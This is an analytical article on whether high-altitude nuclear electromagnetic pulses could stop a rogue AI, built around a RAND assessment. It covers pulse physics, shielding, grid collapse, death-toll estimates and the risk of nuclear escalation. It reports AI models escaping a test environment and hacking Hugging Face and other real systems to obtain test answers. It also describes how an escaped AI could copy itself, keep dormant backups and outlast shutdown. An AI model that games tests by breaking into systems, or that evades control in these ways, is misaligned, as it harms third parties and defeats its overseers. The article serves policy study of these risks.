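# High-altitude electromagnetic pulse as a last resort against a rogue AI

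## What a rogue AI is, and where the idea of using a nuclear pulse came from

A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the Earth produces a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP), a burst of energy that can damage electronics and power grids over a wide area below. Some writers on AI risk have suggested that a government could set off such pulses as a last resort to stop an AI system that has escaped human control and spread around the world. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined the suggestion for RAND, an American policy research organisation, and concluded that HEMP may not be a viable option because the conditions it depends on are extremely unlikely to all hold.

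Four conditions would have to hold. The pulse would have to do enough damage to the equipment that matters, and the United States would need enough suitable warheads and missiles to cover the target area. The attack would have to hurt the AI's prospects more than humanity's, and other nuclear powers would have to refrain from a massive counterattack. How hard these conditions are to meet depends a good deal on the kind of AI, and Vermeer has a very particular kind in mind.

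### Loss of control, and the extreme case

Vermeer defines a loss-of-control event as one in which AI systems operate outside human control and in ways that their developers or users did not intend. A rogue AI is the system responsible for such an event. Both conditions must hold. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice is doing something unintended, but it isn't rogue if its operator can still correct it or switch it off. An AI model that a criminal uses to attack a hospital's network isn't rogue either, because the criminal controls it. The definition doesn't require malice on the AI's part or a minimum level of damage, so it covers anything from a nuisance to a catastrophe.

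At least one event already seems to fit. OpenAI (2026) reported in July that a combination of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research prototype, had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity on its own infrastructure, and OpenAI deactivated the prototype. The models were pursuing a narrow testing goal, and ordinary security work ended the episode, so it was very far from anything that would make a government consider nuclear weapons. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

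Vermeer considers a case at the other end of the range. He assumes that the rogue AI is globally distributed or likely to become so, and that someone has determined that it poses a likely, imminent and catastrophic risk both to broad human well-being and to the US government's ability to keep functioning. He takes his description of the AI from an earlier RAND study of extinction risk that he wrote with Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon. Such an AI might be so entangled with key systems that it could act in the physical world as well as on computer networks. It could survive and function without human maintainers, and its goals would lead it to threaten people on a large scale.

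The part about maintainers matters because today's data centres depend on people for repairs, spare parts and fuel for the backup generators. An AI that still needed those people would be harmed by anything that made their work impossible, and it would have some reason to keep them alive. Once the AI can maintain its own hardware, it no longer needs them, and people lose one of the easier ways to outlast it.

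Vermeer's paper on technical options also assumes that the threat has been confirmed as real and that everyone accepts this. In an actual crisis, officials would have to decide from incomplete evidence whether they were facing an AI acting on its own or something else, such as a foreign government's cyberattack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), which Vermeer co-authored and which came out a month earlier, describes four runs of an exercise built around roughly this problem. Participants played the senior members of the US National Security Council during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They had to work out what the attack meant for national security, discuss courses of action and recommend one. Assuming the diagnosis is a reasonable way to isolate the technical question, but it leaves out what may be the slowest part of any real response.

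### Why an ordinary shutdown would not be enough

Normally, the company that runs an AI system is responsible for shutting it down. When the US congressman Ted Lieu called for AI "kill switches" and clear federal authority to shut down rogue models, DW explained that the company would disable or throttle a number of technical processes rather than use a physical switch. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a finer-grained product for businesses that use AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). It lets an operator halt a single request, one agent or a company's entire account, then blocks the credentials the agent would need to continue.

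All of this assumes that someone in authority controls the machine or account on which the AI is running, which is no longer true once a rogue AI has spread. A trained model is a set of large files, and anyone who can copy them onto a powerful enough computer can run another instance. A model that is good at breaking into computers can do the copying itself. The developer's off switch then stops only the developer's copies. The rest may be on rented servers in a dozen countries, where a US order has no force, or on machines whose owners do not know they are hosting one. A copy that is not running is still a problem, because it can start up again months later.

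A response to a rogue AI can aim for containment or eradication. Containment means stopping the AI from spreading, coordinating or acting, even if copies of it remain. Eradication means removing every copy that works or that anyone or anything could recover. Eradication is much harder, and it is the aim that leads people to consider drastic measures.

How hard it would be to shut down a rogue AI depends on where its copies are running. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) describes a range of cases. At the optimistic end, the AI has reached a limited number of data centres that investigators can easily find, for instance by tracing its Internet addresses, and shutting those down is relatively straightforward. At the pessimistic end, many copies run on personal computers or on a botnet, a network of machines controlled without their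 owners' knowledge, and tracking them down could be "very difficult or effectively impossible". The strongest models now run on specialised server hardware that few households own, which would narrow the search considerably, but a smaller or compressed version that kept most of the abilities would widen it again.

In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed building an off switch into AI chips, which would work only with a valid licence. Axios notes that versions of the technology exist, but the think tank says they would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to get round them. Such a licence could in principle stop a copy of a rogue AI in any country, but only if the copy was running on a chip that required one.

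### How the report arrived at three options

Vermeer analyzed only options that could conceivably have global reach and that the United States might feasibly carry out alone and quickly. Three options met both criteria. The first is HEMP. The second is a shutdown of the global Internet, which would contain the rogue AI by denying it the means to copy itself and coordinate. The third is tool AI, meaning narrow AI systems with their agency removed or restricted, which would also spread and either compete with the rogue AI for computing power or hunt it down and delete it.

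The pulse qualifies because the United States already has the nuclear warheads and missiles, can launch them without anyone's permission, and would affect a very large area at once with each detonation. Vermeer says that few other proposals, if any, would let a single nation produce a global and possibly permanent effect so quickly.

Vermeer's filters exclude cutting the power to data centres and network segmentation, which means dividing a network into parts so that trouble in one cannot reach the next, because both are local. After what he calls an "initial, cursory examination", he also excluded physical strikes on power or computing infrastructure and high-powered microwave weapons, which direct intense radio energy at electronics. He judged that both would be difficult to scale up to the whole world. He left out attempts to deter, coerce or persuade the AI because these are not technical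 measures.

Vermeer says that the excluded local and nontechnical measures are probably critical elements of any overall strategy, and he suggests microwave weapons and strikes as subjects for future work. Where the targets are known and a global effect is unnecessary, he thinks other responses, such as cutting the power, would probably be better than a pulse. The shortlist therefore doesn't rank nuclear detonations above cutting power to a data centre, and a measure's exclusion doesn't mean that it would work badly.

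The filters are also looser than they first appear, because "conceivably" lets in options that look doubtful on closer inspection. The Internet shutdown is supposed to be something the United States could do alone, yet Vermeer finds it unclear whether anyone could manage it without the timely agreement of several other countries. In another way the filters are stricter than they appear, because they rule out local measures that many governments take together. If fifty countries cut power to their own data centres at the same time, the reach would be close to global, but the plan would fail the second filter because nobody can negotiate it from scratch in a crisis. Vermeer concludes that planning and coordination before a crisis could open up options that his analysis had to exclude.

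The paper belongs to RAND's Expert Insights series and runs to about sixteen pages before the references. Its only author, Vermeer, is a senior physical scientist at RAND with a doctorate in inorganic chemistry. Its named peer reviewers were Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University and Henry Hargrove of RAND. Vermeer calls the work preliminary and exploratory. He ran no experiments or simulations, and he relies mostly on one technical study from 2010 for the behaviour of the pulse. The paper is a careful first look at a question that few people had treated seriously in public, and it seems wrong to cite it as a full RAND assessment of a nuclear option.

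Vermeer says that HEMP may not be viable, but near the end of the paper he keeps it in the "layered strategy" as an absolute last resort for cases where everything else has failed and an existential threat remains, especially if the AI has a robust physical presence in the world. The two statements can be reconciled, since a measure that will probably fail may still be worth trying when the alternative is extinction, but only if trying it would not make matters worse. His third and fourth conditions address that risk.

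### Earlier versions of the idea

Versions of the proposal circulated for a different purpose in online forums about AI risk. Contributors there discuss "pivotal acts", drastic steps by a single person, institution or AI that would permanently change humanity's prospects. A common example is to "burn all GPUs", meaning to destroy the graphics processors that train and run AI models. One contributor asked whether a few high-altitude nuclear explosions could achieve much the same thing. Most replies were discouraging. One respondent doubted that a pulse would ruin the processors themselves, though it might cut off their power or network connection. Another objection was that violence on that scale would unite people against whoever was responsible and achieve only a single delay. Restricting the supply of hardware seemed likely to gain more time, since only a few factories in the world make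 the most advanced chips.

The aim in that discussion was to prevent anyone from building a dangerous AI, so arguments for the older proposal do not automatically apply to stopping an AI that has already escaped. Destroying half of the world's AI chips would delay development, and destroying three quarters would delay it further. But destroying three quarters of the machines an escaped AI runs on may achieve very little, because the surviving copies can spread again. Those copies could also be anywhere, whereas large stocks of chips are in buildings that a government can locate.

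An essay from the same forums, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, comes closer to the use that Vermeer considers. It describes a hypothetical "AI immune system" for the world, made up of a far more secure Internet and a distributed network of non-nuclear pulse emitters that would physically shut down any infrastructure that appeared to be running rogue AI agents. Many different actors could build such a system, and they would build it in advance. The network would need a reliable way to tell infected machines from healthy ones. With a poor detector, it would either destroy healthy data centres or miss the rogue AI, and a capable AI might learn to trigger false alarms. Some of the machines would also be in countries that had never agreed to host an emitter. A high-altitude pulse needs no detector because it hits everything beneath it, but that indiscriminate damage is one of its main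 drawbacks.

By the middle of 2025 the idea had reached a research paper, if only just. Barnett and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that wants governments to be able to halt dangerous AI development, presented their paper at a workshop in Vancouver that July. Most of it concerns measures for calmer times, such as tracking AI chips and inspecting data centres. An appendix deals with emergencies. It begins with finding the hardware that a rogue AI is using and with slowing its spread, for example through identity checks at the cloud providers, financial services and online job platforms that it might use to gather resources. For an AI that has already spread widely beyond data centres, the appendix names three last-resort measures:

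- shutting down parts of the electrical grid
- EMP weapons that disable electronics over a wide area
- pervasive cyber weapons

This is thin support for HEMP. The three authors offer these measures as approaches that further research might include, without recommending any of them, and say it is unclear whether shutting down such an AI is technically feasible at all. They do not specify nuclear weapons. Elsewhere in the paper they rate the technological readiness of each measure they discuss as high, medium or low, but they give the emergency measures no rating. Pulse weapons appear on both their list and Vermeer's, and their cyber weapons are similar to his tool AI. Shutting down the grid is not one of his three options, although he mentions cutting power to a region as something authorities might prefer to a pulse.

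Vermeer cites a CNBC article for the suggestion that HEMP might serve as a last resort, and does not cite that paper or the forum discussions. The article, by Kevin Williams and published on 24 July 2025, is about why nobody should count on a "kill switch" to save humanity from an AI takeover. Others had mostly made the suggestion in passing, and Vermeer's contribution was to write down what would have to be true for it to work.

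## Whether the pulse would disable the computers a rogue AI runs on

A nuclear pulse helps against a rogue AI only if it stops the AI's computers. Vermeer's first two conditions, enough damage and enough weapons, concern whether it would. Vermeer complained in an interview for Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* that people suggest "wild options" without considering how effective they would be.

### How the pulse forms and what it acts on

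*The Early-Time (E1) High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) and Its Impact* (Savage, Gilbert and Radasky, 2010) explains the physics Vermeer relies on. Savage, Gilbert and Radasky worked at Metatech, a Californian company that specialises in electromagnetic threats, and wrote the paper for Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

A nuclear explosion releases roughly 0.1 percent of its energy as gamma rays. If the explosion is above the atmosphere, the gamma rays heading downwards meet very little air until they are about 40 km above the ground. Between about 40 and 20 km, they collide with air molecules and knock electrons loose. The Earth's magnetic field bends the paths of these electrons in the same direction, and their sideways motion amounts to a huge electric current, which gives off a radio wave like the current in a radio mast. The wave and the gamma rays both travel at the speed of light,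 so each layer of air adds to the wave as it passes, and the pulse grows until the gamma rays run out. No nuclear radiation reaches the ground with the pulse.

This first part of the pulse, called E1, peaks within a few nanoseconds (billionths of a second) and is over in about a microsecond. It is the main threat to electronics because it induces voltages in anything that conducts electricity, including cables, circuit boards and the wiring inside a computer. E2 follows, and is much weaker, with effects similar to those of lightning. E3 comes last, when the explosion distorts the Earth's magnetic field and hot debris rises through it. E3 is also weak, but it lasts far longer, and a slowly changing field can drive currents through very long conductors. It is therefore a serious threat to power lines but hardly affects servers.

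Vermeer considers a strategy that uses only E1 to damage electronics. He treats E3 mainly as a source of collateral damage, although he suggests that future work could examine using it to cut off the AI's power.

The usual benchmark for E1 is a peak field strength of 50,000 volts per metre (V/m). Savage and colleagues calculate that the field a mile from a 10-kilowatt FM radio station is about 73,500 times weaker. Yet the pulse delivers only about 0.1 joules per square metre, as much as the radio station delivers at that distance in about three minutes. The pulse is dangerous because this energy arrives in billionths of a second, too quickly for a tiny component to shed the heat.

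Larger weapons barely raise the peak field. Gamma rays from the burst knock electrons loose from the air, creating a current that produces the field. Those electrons also free many more, which makes the air conductive and weakens the field. Extra gamma rays increase both the current and the conductivity, so the field levels off. The field is below the peak across most of the ground under a burst. In one example from Savage and colleagues, the average over the whole exposed area is about an eighth of the maximum, or roughly 6,000 V/m.

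### How much of the field would reach a chip

The voltage in a short conductor is roughly the field strength multiplied by the conductor's length. At the benchmark peak of 50,000 volts per metre, a conductor 1 cm long would pick up about 500 volts. Chips normally work at a few volts or less, so Vermeer says this could be enough to destroy small components permanently.

That calculation applies to a device in the open. A building weakens the field, and engineers measure the reduction in decibels (dB), with every 20 dB cutting the field tenfold. In Vermeer's example, a windowless building with metal siding gives 20 dB of protection, so the field inside would be 5,000 V/m and the same conductor would pick up 50 volts. Masonry and concrete give less protection, but still a significant amount.

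Vermeer takes these building figures from *Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Protection and Resilience Guidelines for Critical Infrastructure and Equipment* (2019), which the National Coordinating Center for Communications published. The centre, part of the US Department of Homeland Security, sets out four levels of protection according to how long an outage an organisation can tolerate. Level 1 consists of cheap precautions, such as surge protectors and unplugging spare equipment. Level 2 adds better surge protection and fibre-optic cables, which do not pick up the pulse if they contain no metal. Level 3 is for data centres and other sites that can tolerate only minutes of outage, and calls for racks, rooms or buildings with at least 30 dB of shielding. Level 4 follows military standards and requires at least 80 dB.

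| Shielding | Field at the equipment | Voltage in 1 cm | Voltage in 10 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50,000 V/m | 500 V | 5,000 V |
| 20 dB (metal siding, no windows) | 5,000 V/m | 50 V | 500 V |
| 30 dB (Level 3) | about 1,600 V/m | about 16 V | about 160 V |
| 80 dB (Level 4) | 5 V/m | 0.05 V | 0.5 V |

An ordinary data centre probably falls in the upper half of this table. Vermeer suggests that the materials and designs of large computing facilities may protect them especially well, but he gives no measurements from one. The National Coordinating Center for Communications estimates that Level 3 protection would cost far less than 1 percent of the system's price at many sites, and Level 4 would cost 1 to 5 percent if the designers planned for it from the start. An AI with money and some ability to act in the physical world could afford that, and so could any government that wanted to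 keep its own data centres running.

The table leaves out cables, which may matter more than anything in it. A long cable outside a building collects far more energy than a circuit board, and it can carry the surge through a hole in the shielding. The amount it collects depends on the direction it runs as well as its length. Savage and colleagues calculated average voltages for wires in random positions under a typical burst, and got 2,000 to 6,000 volts for a 100-metre overhead line. Making the line ten times longer raised the average only to between 3,000 and 7,000 volts. A vertical wire just 4 metres long picked up 1,200 to 4,000 volts, several times more than a 100-metre cable lying on the ground.

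The effect then depends on the device. Surge protectors can divert the voltage, and modern electronics often have some built-in protection against static shocks, though Vermeer says the amount varies widely. Equipment is more vulnerable when it is running, because the pulse can open a path that lets the device's own power supply burn it out. Savage and colleagues recommend switching equipment off and disconnecting long cables if there is any warning. An unplugged drive holding a backup copy of the AI is already off and disconnected, so it would be among the equipment most likely to survive. This is a serious problem if the aim is to eradicate the AI.

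### What the nuclear tests and laboratory tests found

The best-known evidence comes from Starfish Prime, a July 1962 test in which the United States detonated a 1.4-megaton weapon 400 km above the Pacific. The pulse had few effects in Hawaii, about 1,400 km away, although people often cite the test as proof that a pulse would end modern life. Burglar alarms and air-raid sirens went off, and some street lights went out while others came on. A microwave telecommunications system failed, and a radio transmitter used in an experiment was damaged.

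Hawaii's experience offers little reassurance, because the island was near the edge of the exposed area, where the field was much weaker than the maximum, and was too small to have long transmission lines. Its equipment also relied on vacuum tubes and electromechanical relays, which are hardier than microchips. The Soviet Union's tests over land that same year did more damage. A buried communication line failed more than 600 km from the point below the burst, power-line insulators broke, and diesel generators stopped working. The Soviet equipment was also very old-fashioned by today's standards.

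According to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Nominal High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) Waveforms*, researchers stopped collecting experimental data on HEMP when atmospheric nuclear testing ended. Later evidence of how equipment responds comes mostly from simulators and from laboratories that inject an electrical pulse into a device through one of its sockets.

Metatech ran a series of injection tests in the early 2000s for the EMP Commission, a body that the US Congress created to assess the threat. The engineers sent a pulse about 50 nanoseconds wide into one socket of a running device, checked whether it still worked, then raised the voltage and tried again. Most of the devices were controllers and relays for the power grid, but the engineers also tested an ordinary PC and a small network switch:

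- The switch stopped communicating on all eight of its ports at 2,000 to 2,500 volts, and recovered after a power reset.
- The PC's network connections failed at 4,500 to 5,000 volts, and worked again after a reboot.
- Its serial port, an old type of connector, died at 750 volts.
- Its mains power connection came through unharmed.

These voltages are close to what Savage and colleagues expect on exposed cables, so widespread disruption is plausible. But the parts of the PC that an AI would most need either survived or worked again after a restart. Such an interruption would do little to stop the AI unless it lasted long enough for people to take other action against it.

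The single-socket method may understate the damage, since a real pulse would strike every cable at once. Baker (2017), in *EMP Knots Untied*, also argues that a temporary upset usually amounts to permanent damage when nobody is present to restart the system, and that the failure of a limited number of systems can spread through the networks that depend on them. A data centre could be vulnerable in this way even if every processor survived, because its chips need cooling and cooling plant depends on industrial controllers. In the Metatech tests, 1,000 volts permanently damaged an output on one such controller. However, data centres generally have staff or remote tools for restarting machines, and the AI that Vermeer imagines can maintain its own hardware.

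An AI server in 2026 has little in common with an office PC from 2003. The Commission's 2008 report also analyzed tests on computer servers and Internet routers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *High Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) and High Power Microwave (HPM) Devices*. Those machines are more relevant, but they are also nearly two decades old or more. Idaho National Laboratory, in a study of threats to the grid for the US Department of Energy, found many of its sources lacking because the tests were so old.

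Newer tests sometimes conflict with older ones. In the Commission's tests, protective relays, which disconnect faulty parts of the grid, suffered serious upsets and some damage at about 3,000 to 5,000 volts. The Electric Power Research Institute reported in 2019 that failures began at 15,000 volts. A US Air Force task force on electromagnetic threats (EDTF 2019) pointed out the threefold difference and criticised the institute's lower estimates of failure. Since specialists disagree this much about one kind of relay, nobody can confidently predict how a country's computers would fare.

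Most of the work that supports a high estimate of the danger also comes from a small group of people. William Radasky, the founder of Metatech, co-wrote both the 2010 study and the 2019 guidelines, so Vermeer's two main technical sources are not independent of each other. George Baker, who gave the 2017 briefing, wrote the first version of the guidelines. They may still be right, and few other people have the relevant experience, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked separately.

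Vermeer concludes that the overall effect probably can't be known without setting off an actual HEMP, and that there is no practical way to resolve the uncertainty. The engineers largely support him. Savage and colleagues say that calculations often fail to identify which part of a system will break, or to predict the voltage within a factor of ten. Baker similarly finds that the combined uncertainty spans orders of magnitude. Components behave differently at extreme voltages, sparks jump in unexpected places, and a small change in the cable layout can alter the result.

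Still, the claim is too strong if it means that further research would be useless. A laboratory could learn a good deal about one kind of target by exposing a current AI server, or a whole rack with its power and cooling equipment, to a simulated pulse. The test wouldn't show what would happen to millions of different machines in different buildings, all hit within a few thousandths of a second while the grid around them failed. On present evidence, a strong pulse seems likely to disrupt many computers and very unlikely to destroy all of them.

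### Whether a failed grid would starve the AI

The power grid may be an easier target than the computers. Its long outdoor lines pick up both E1 and E3, and Vermeer thinks a pulse might disrupt it even where shielding protects the electronics. The EMP Commission's *Report of the Commission to Assess the Threat to the United States* (2008) warned that a single attack could shut down a large part of the grid in the exposed area almost instantly. Some critical components were no longer made in the United States, and replacing them ordinarily took up to a year.

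However, large data centres usually have batteries that take over at once in a power cut and diesel generators that start soon afterwards, and some new AI data centres generate electricity from gas on site. The National Coordinating Center for Communications recommends a week's fuel even at Level 1, and 30 days of protected power and fuel at Level 3, though many data centres may not meet these standards. Backup power may also not survive the pulse, since generators have electronic controls of their own and the Soviet generators failed in 1962.

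If the generators survive, the AI has days or weeks before the fuel runs out. It could use that time to copy itself to places with power, if its network connections still worked. After that it would need fuel deliveries, or a site with its own solar panels or gas well. Its stored files would survive the loss of power, so damage to the grid could slow the AI, perhaps for a long time, or at best contain it, but would not destroy it.

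### How many detonations it would take

The second condition depends first on how many detonations it would take to cover the country. Vermeer estimates that each detonation would expose about 100,000 km² to a field above 75 percent of the peak. He read this figure off a diagram in the 2010 study, so it is approximate. The contiguous United States covers about 8 million km², so covering it would take about 80 detonations, near the middle of Vermeer's range of 50 to 100.

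For a global attack, he assumes for illustration that the pulse would have to cover a tenth of the world's land, or about 15 million km², which would take 150 detonations. By the same calculation, covering all of the land would take 1,500.

The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American nuclear weapons, put the US stockpile at 3,748 warheads as of September 2023. Vermeer's 150 detonations would use about 4 percent of the stockpile, and complete coverage would use 40 percent. But many of the warheads are in storage, and some are aircraft bombs or cruise missiles, which cannot reach space. The condition also requires appropriate designs and delivery vehicles, and Vermeer assumes that these would be available only for a relatively small set of targets, such as one country's data centres.

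The calculation also leaves out failed launches and overlaps between the exposed areas. The detonations could not all happen at once, because each one ionises the upper atmosphere, filling it with loose electric charges, and the next pulse would not form properly until the air had recovered. Vermeer says the length of this gap is unknown. During it, surviving copies of the AI could spread into areas that had already been hit.

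A single detonation affects more than a million square kilometres, but most of that area gets less than half of the peak field. If that weaker field were enough to disable the important equipment, far fewer detonations would be needed, but nobody can say whether it would be. However, a metal-clad building cuts even the peak field by 90 percent, so some computers might survive directly under a burst.

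### Scattered devices and known data centres

Covering a large enough area is a problem mainly if the AI is running on consumer devices. A botnet of home computers could span every inhabited continent, and if the pulse missed even a small part of it, enough copies might survive for the AI to recover. Individual devices can also be hard to disable. Savage and colleagues doubt that a pulse would affect something as small as a wristwatch, and they expect only a small fraction of cars to stop working, partly because a car's cables are short. A laptop running on its battery has no long cables. A desktop computer with a network cable and a mains lead is more exposed, but it might only need a restart.

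If an AI needs specialised servers, the number of weapons would not be an obstacle. But if the authorities can reach those servers, they can cut the power, which makes the pulse unnecessary.

A pulse has a clearer purpose when the data centre's location is known but the government of the country it is in can't or won't shut it down. Even then, the detonation would expose a million square kilometres or more to the pulse in order to reach one building, and that building's walls might protect the computers inside.

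## Harm to people and the risk of nuclear retaliation

A pulse that reached an AI's data centre would also reach the power lines, water pumps and telephone exchanges that people for hundreds of kilometres around depend on. Under Vermeer's third and fourth conditions, the attack must hurt the AI's prospects more than humanity's and must not provoke a massive nuclear counterattack.

### What would fail with the grid

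The explosion itself would hurt almost nobody, because no nuclear radiation would reach the ground. People would die later, from the loss of electricity and everything that runs on it.

Water, food, fuel, communications, transport, payments and emergency services all need power. Most have some backup, so they would not all stop at once. The EMP Commission warned in *Critical National Infrastructures* (2008) that once batteries, standby fuel and spare workers run out, each failure slows the repair of the others. An electricity company can't easily mend its lines if its crews have no fuel and its engineers can't telephone each other. Companies normally borrow crews from outside the affected area, but after a pulse that affects a wide area, those crews would probably be busy at home. Automation has also let companies run with small staffs, so few people still know how to operate the systems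 by hand.

The Commission gives a small example from 1999, when a ship's radar 25 miles off San Diego interfered with the wireless links that controlled valves in the county's water and gas systems. Technicians had to go out and turn the valves by hand, and the water authority later wrote of a potential "catastrophic failure" of its aqueduct. The incident affected only one county, where the roads and telephones still worked and the controllers were undamaged.

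### Where the figure of 90 percent comes from

The Commission thought that parts of the grid could stay out of service for months to a year or more, and that "many people may ultimately die". The preface to its 2008 report gives no number, and estimates of the death toll come mostly from what its members and supporters told Congress. According to The National Interest's *Millions of Americans Could Die*, commissioner Lowell Wood said in 2004 that a blackout of more than a year would kill tens of millions of people and perhaps many more.

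The best-known death estimate, 90 percent of Americans, comes from an exchange about a novel. In the transcript of the House Armed Services Committee's *Threat Posed by Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Attack* (2008), Congressman Roscoe Bartlett described the then-unpublished *One Second After*, in which 90 percent of the population is dead a year after a pulse attack. He asked William Graham, the Commission's chairman, whether this was realistic. Graham replied that it was "in the correct range", reasoning that a basically rural economy could probably support about 30 million people, 10 percent of the population at the time.

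Peter Vincent Pry, who had been on the Commission's staff, repeated the figure as "up to 9 of 10 Americans" in *The EMP Threat* (2015). James Woolsey, a former CIA director, gave a Senate committee two estimates, two-thirds or 90 percent dead within a year or so, as Power Magazine reported. The EMP Commission's *Assessing the Threat from Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP)* (2017) was vaguer and warned of the death of "a large fraction" of the population. It made a similar argument from history but used a different number, fewer than 60 million people in the country in the 1800s.

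Sixty million would be nearly a fifth of today's population, so the same reasoning gives roughly twice as many survivors as Graham's version. The United States was growing quickly and exporting grain in the nineteenth century, so its population then doesn't show how many people the land could feed. But as the Commission pointed out, people then had skills and tools that few Americans have now. In his exchange with Bartlett, Graham cited no model of food supplies, disease, migration or foreign aid. The ninety percent figure is therefore an expert's guess about a case in which almost nothing gets repaired for a year, and it seems wrong to treat it as a forecast.

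Foreign aid would matter less if the pulses covered much of the world. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, by Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, modelled crop yields after large-scale damage to electrical infrastructure and named nuclear detonations in the upper atmosphere as one possible cause. ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after global disasters, estimates in *Catastrophic Risks to Food* that staple food production could fall by up to 48 percent if industrial output collapsed completely, though its outlook is less bleak than that number suggests. *Feeding Everyone if Industry is Disabled* (Cole, Denkenberger and colleagues, 2016) concluded that non-industrial methods could feed everyone on Earth several times over. But people would have to organise those methods and move the food with little fuel and few working telephones.

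### The case for a shorter blackout

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), funded by electricity companies, reached a much milder conclusion in 2019. Its engineers modelled the surges that a single burst would cause in the high-voltage transmission system and compared them with the surges that equipment withstood in the laboratory. According to the EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them*, a moderately powerful E1 pulse would disrupt or damage about 5 percent of the protective relays on the transmission lines of an interconnection, one of the large linked grids that serve the country. A more severe pulse would affect about 15 percent.

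E3 threatens the grid's transformers, which raise and lower voltage. The currents it drives through power lines saturate a transformer's magnetic core, so the transformer overheats and absorbs reactive power, which the grid needs to maintain its voltage. If the voltage falls too far, a whole region can lose power. EPRI found that such a voltage collapse could black out several states, but it did not expect immediate, widespread damage to transformers. EPRI's earlier *Magnetohydrodynamic Electromagnetic Pulse Assessment of the Continental U.S. Electric Grid* examined single bursts over 11 places and also found no nationwide collapse.

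The death toll depends heavily on whether the grid only collapses or is also damaged. Operators can usually restart an intact grid within days, while a large transformer may take a year or more to replace. EPRI therefore rejected the idea of a nationwide blackout lasting for years. It listed protections, including shielded cables, surge filters, spare relays, spare transformers and devices that block the slow currents. According to Power Magazine's *EMP Threat Real but Limited, EPRI Says in Much-Anticipated Report*, EPRI expected recovery to take about as long as after other large power cuts, but only if companies had installed the protections against the initial pulse. At the time, EPRI was starting to test such measures at just over a dozen substations.

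The Air Force's Electromagnetic Defense Task Force criticized the study in *Electromagnetic Pulse Threats to America's Electric Grid* (2019). Apart from the dispute over relay tests, it objected that EPRI had modelled only one weapon and had left out power stations and local distribution. EPRI had also assumed a burst at 200 km, where the peak E1 field is about 65 percent lower than at 75 km, the height that would produce the strongest E1. The task force's most telling example was the 2003 blackout, which began when trees touched power lines and left about 50 million people without electricity. EPRI predicted that a nuclear pulse over the same grid would cut off only about 40 percent as much electrical load as that blackout did, even though relays would malfunction at thousands of points at once. That prediction looks optimistic, but the 2003 blackout shows how far a failure can spread and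 gives little indication of how long it would last.

EPRI's newer work supports its view that a pulse is unlikely to cause the immediate loss of hundreds of transformers. Its *Updated Late-Time High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (E3 HEMP) Transformer Thermal Assessment* (2022) used 89 models of how transformers heat up, where the 2019 study had used five. EPRI assumed that the grid stayed up throughout the pulse, which is the worst case for overheating. With a peak E3 field of 50 volts per kilometre, a level the Department of Energy had specified for possible future threats, 8 transformers were at risk in the worst location. With a Los Alamos National Laboratory model of the pulse, which had a lower peak but covered a larger area, 49 were at risk. However, the Commission had recommended planning for 85 volts per kilometre, and EPRI did not evaluate how losing 49 transformers would affect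 the grid.

In *Speed to Power on a Firm Foundation* (2025), Secure the Grid still warned that E3 could do catastrophic damage through unprotected transformers. But EPRI's engineering analysis is more detailed than any analysis supporting the 90 percent figure, and a single burst seems more likely to cause a severe regional blackout than the end of American society.

That conclusion is less reassuring here, because an attack on a rogue AI would need dozens of bursts to cover the United States and perhaps hundreds for a global effect. Every region that might send repair crews or spare parts would be affected at the same time. The attackers would also choose low bursts to get the strongest E1, and EPRI's assumptions were mildest for E1. E3 might be weaker at those heights than in the worst case, which the task force places at 150 km.

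Even if EPRI is right, the case for a strike is not much stronger, because electronics and grids tougher than the Commission feared would let more of the AI's computers survive the pulse along with more people. If they are as fragile as the Commission feared, the pulse would harm both the AI and everyone else. The third condition requires the AI's equipment to be more fragile than the equipment people depend on, but a data centre with thick walls and its own generators is usually better protected than a town's water supply.

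### Whether the AI would recover first

Vermeer's strongest point about the third condition is that the AI might survive through shielded robots, which the pulse would largely spare, or restore itself from backups. People would by then have crippled the computing, telecommunications and power systems they might need to fight it. Vermeer calls this outcome "extremely counterproductive", and that seems fair.

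If the pulse destroyed 90 percent of the AI's computers, people would still have to find the other 10 percent by examining network traffic, comparing reports from different countries and sending teams to suspicious sites. All of that would be much harder without telephones or electricity, and while the government was also trying to feed its population. People might not be able to tell whether the strike had worked, because a surviving AI that stayed inactive would look much the same as one that had been destroyed.

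A blackout might set an AI back for years if it still relied on human technicians, but the AI Vermeer has in mind does not. The less an AI depends on people, the more dangerous it is, and the less a general collapse would hurt it compared with them. The third condition is therefore hardest to meet in the cases that might make a government desperate enough to try a pulse.

### Why other countries would see a first strike

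In a global attack, the United States would use its nuclear weapons to cripple other countries' infrastructure. Vermeer says that without communication beforehand, the attack would look "exactly like a preemptive nuclear strike" and invite a response in kind from adversaries and even partners.

A country watching the launches could see the missiles coming but not tell what they were for. The same type of rocket can carry a warhead meant to explode in space or one meant for a missile silo, and an intercontinental missile takes only about half an hour to arrive. A pulse is also a plausible way to open a nuclear war. The EMP Commission recalled in 2017 that, during the Cold War, the United States feared the Soviet Union would use one to suppress the American national command and its ability to respond. Radasky and Pry's *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) Attack* describes blacking out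 the grid as an additional objective of such an attack, alongside disabling the victim's nuclear retaliatory forces. Russian or Chinese officers who saw American missiles rising would have good reason to fear the same kind of attack.

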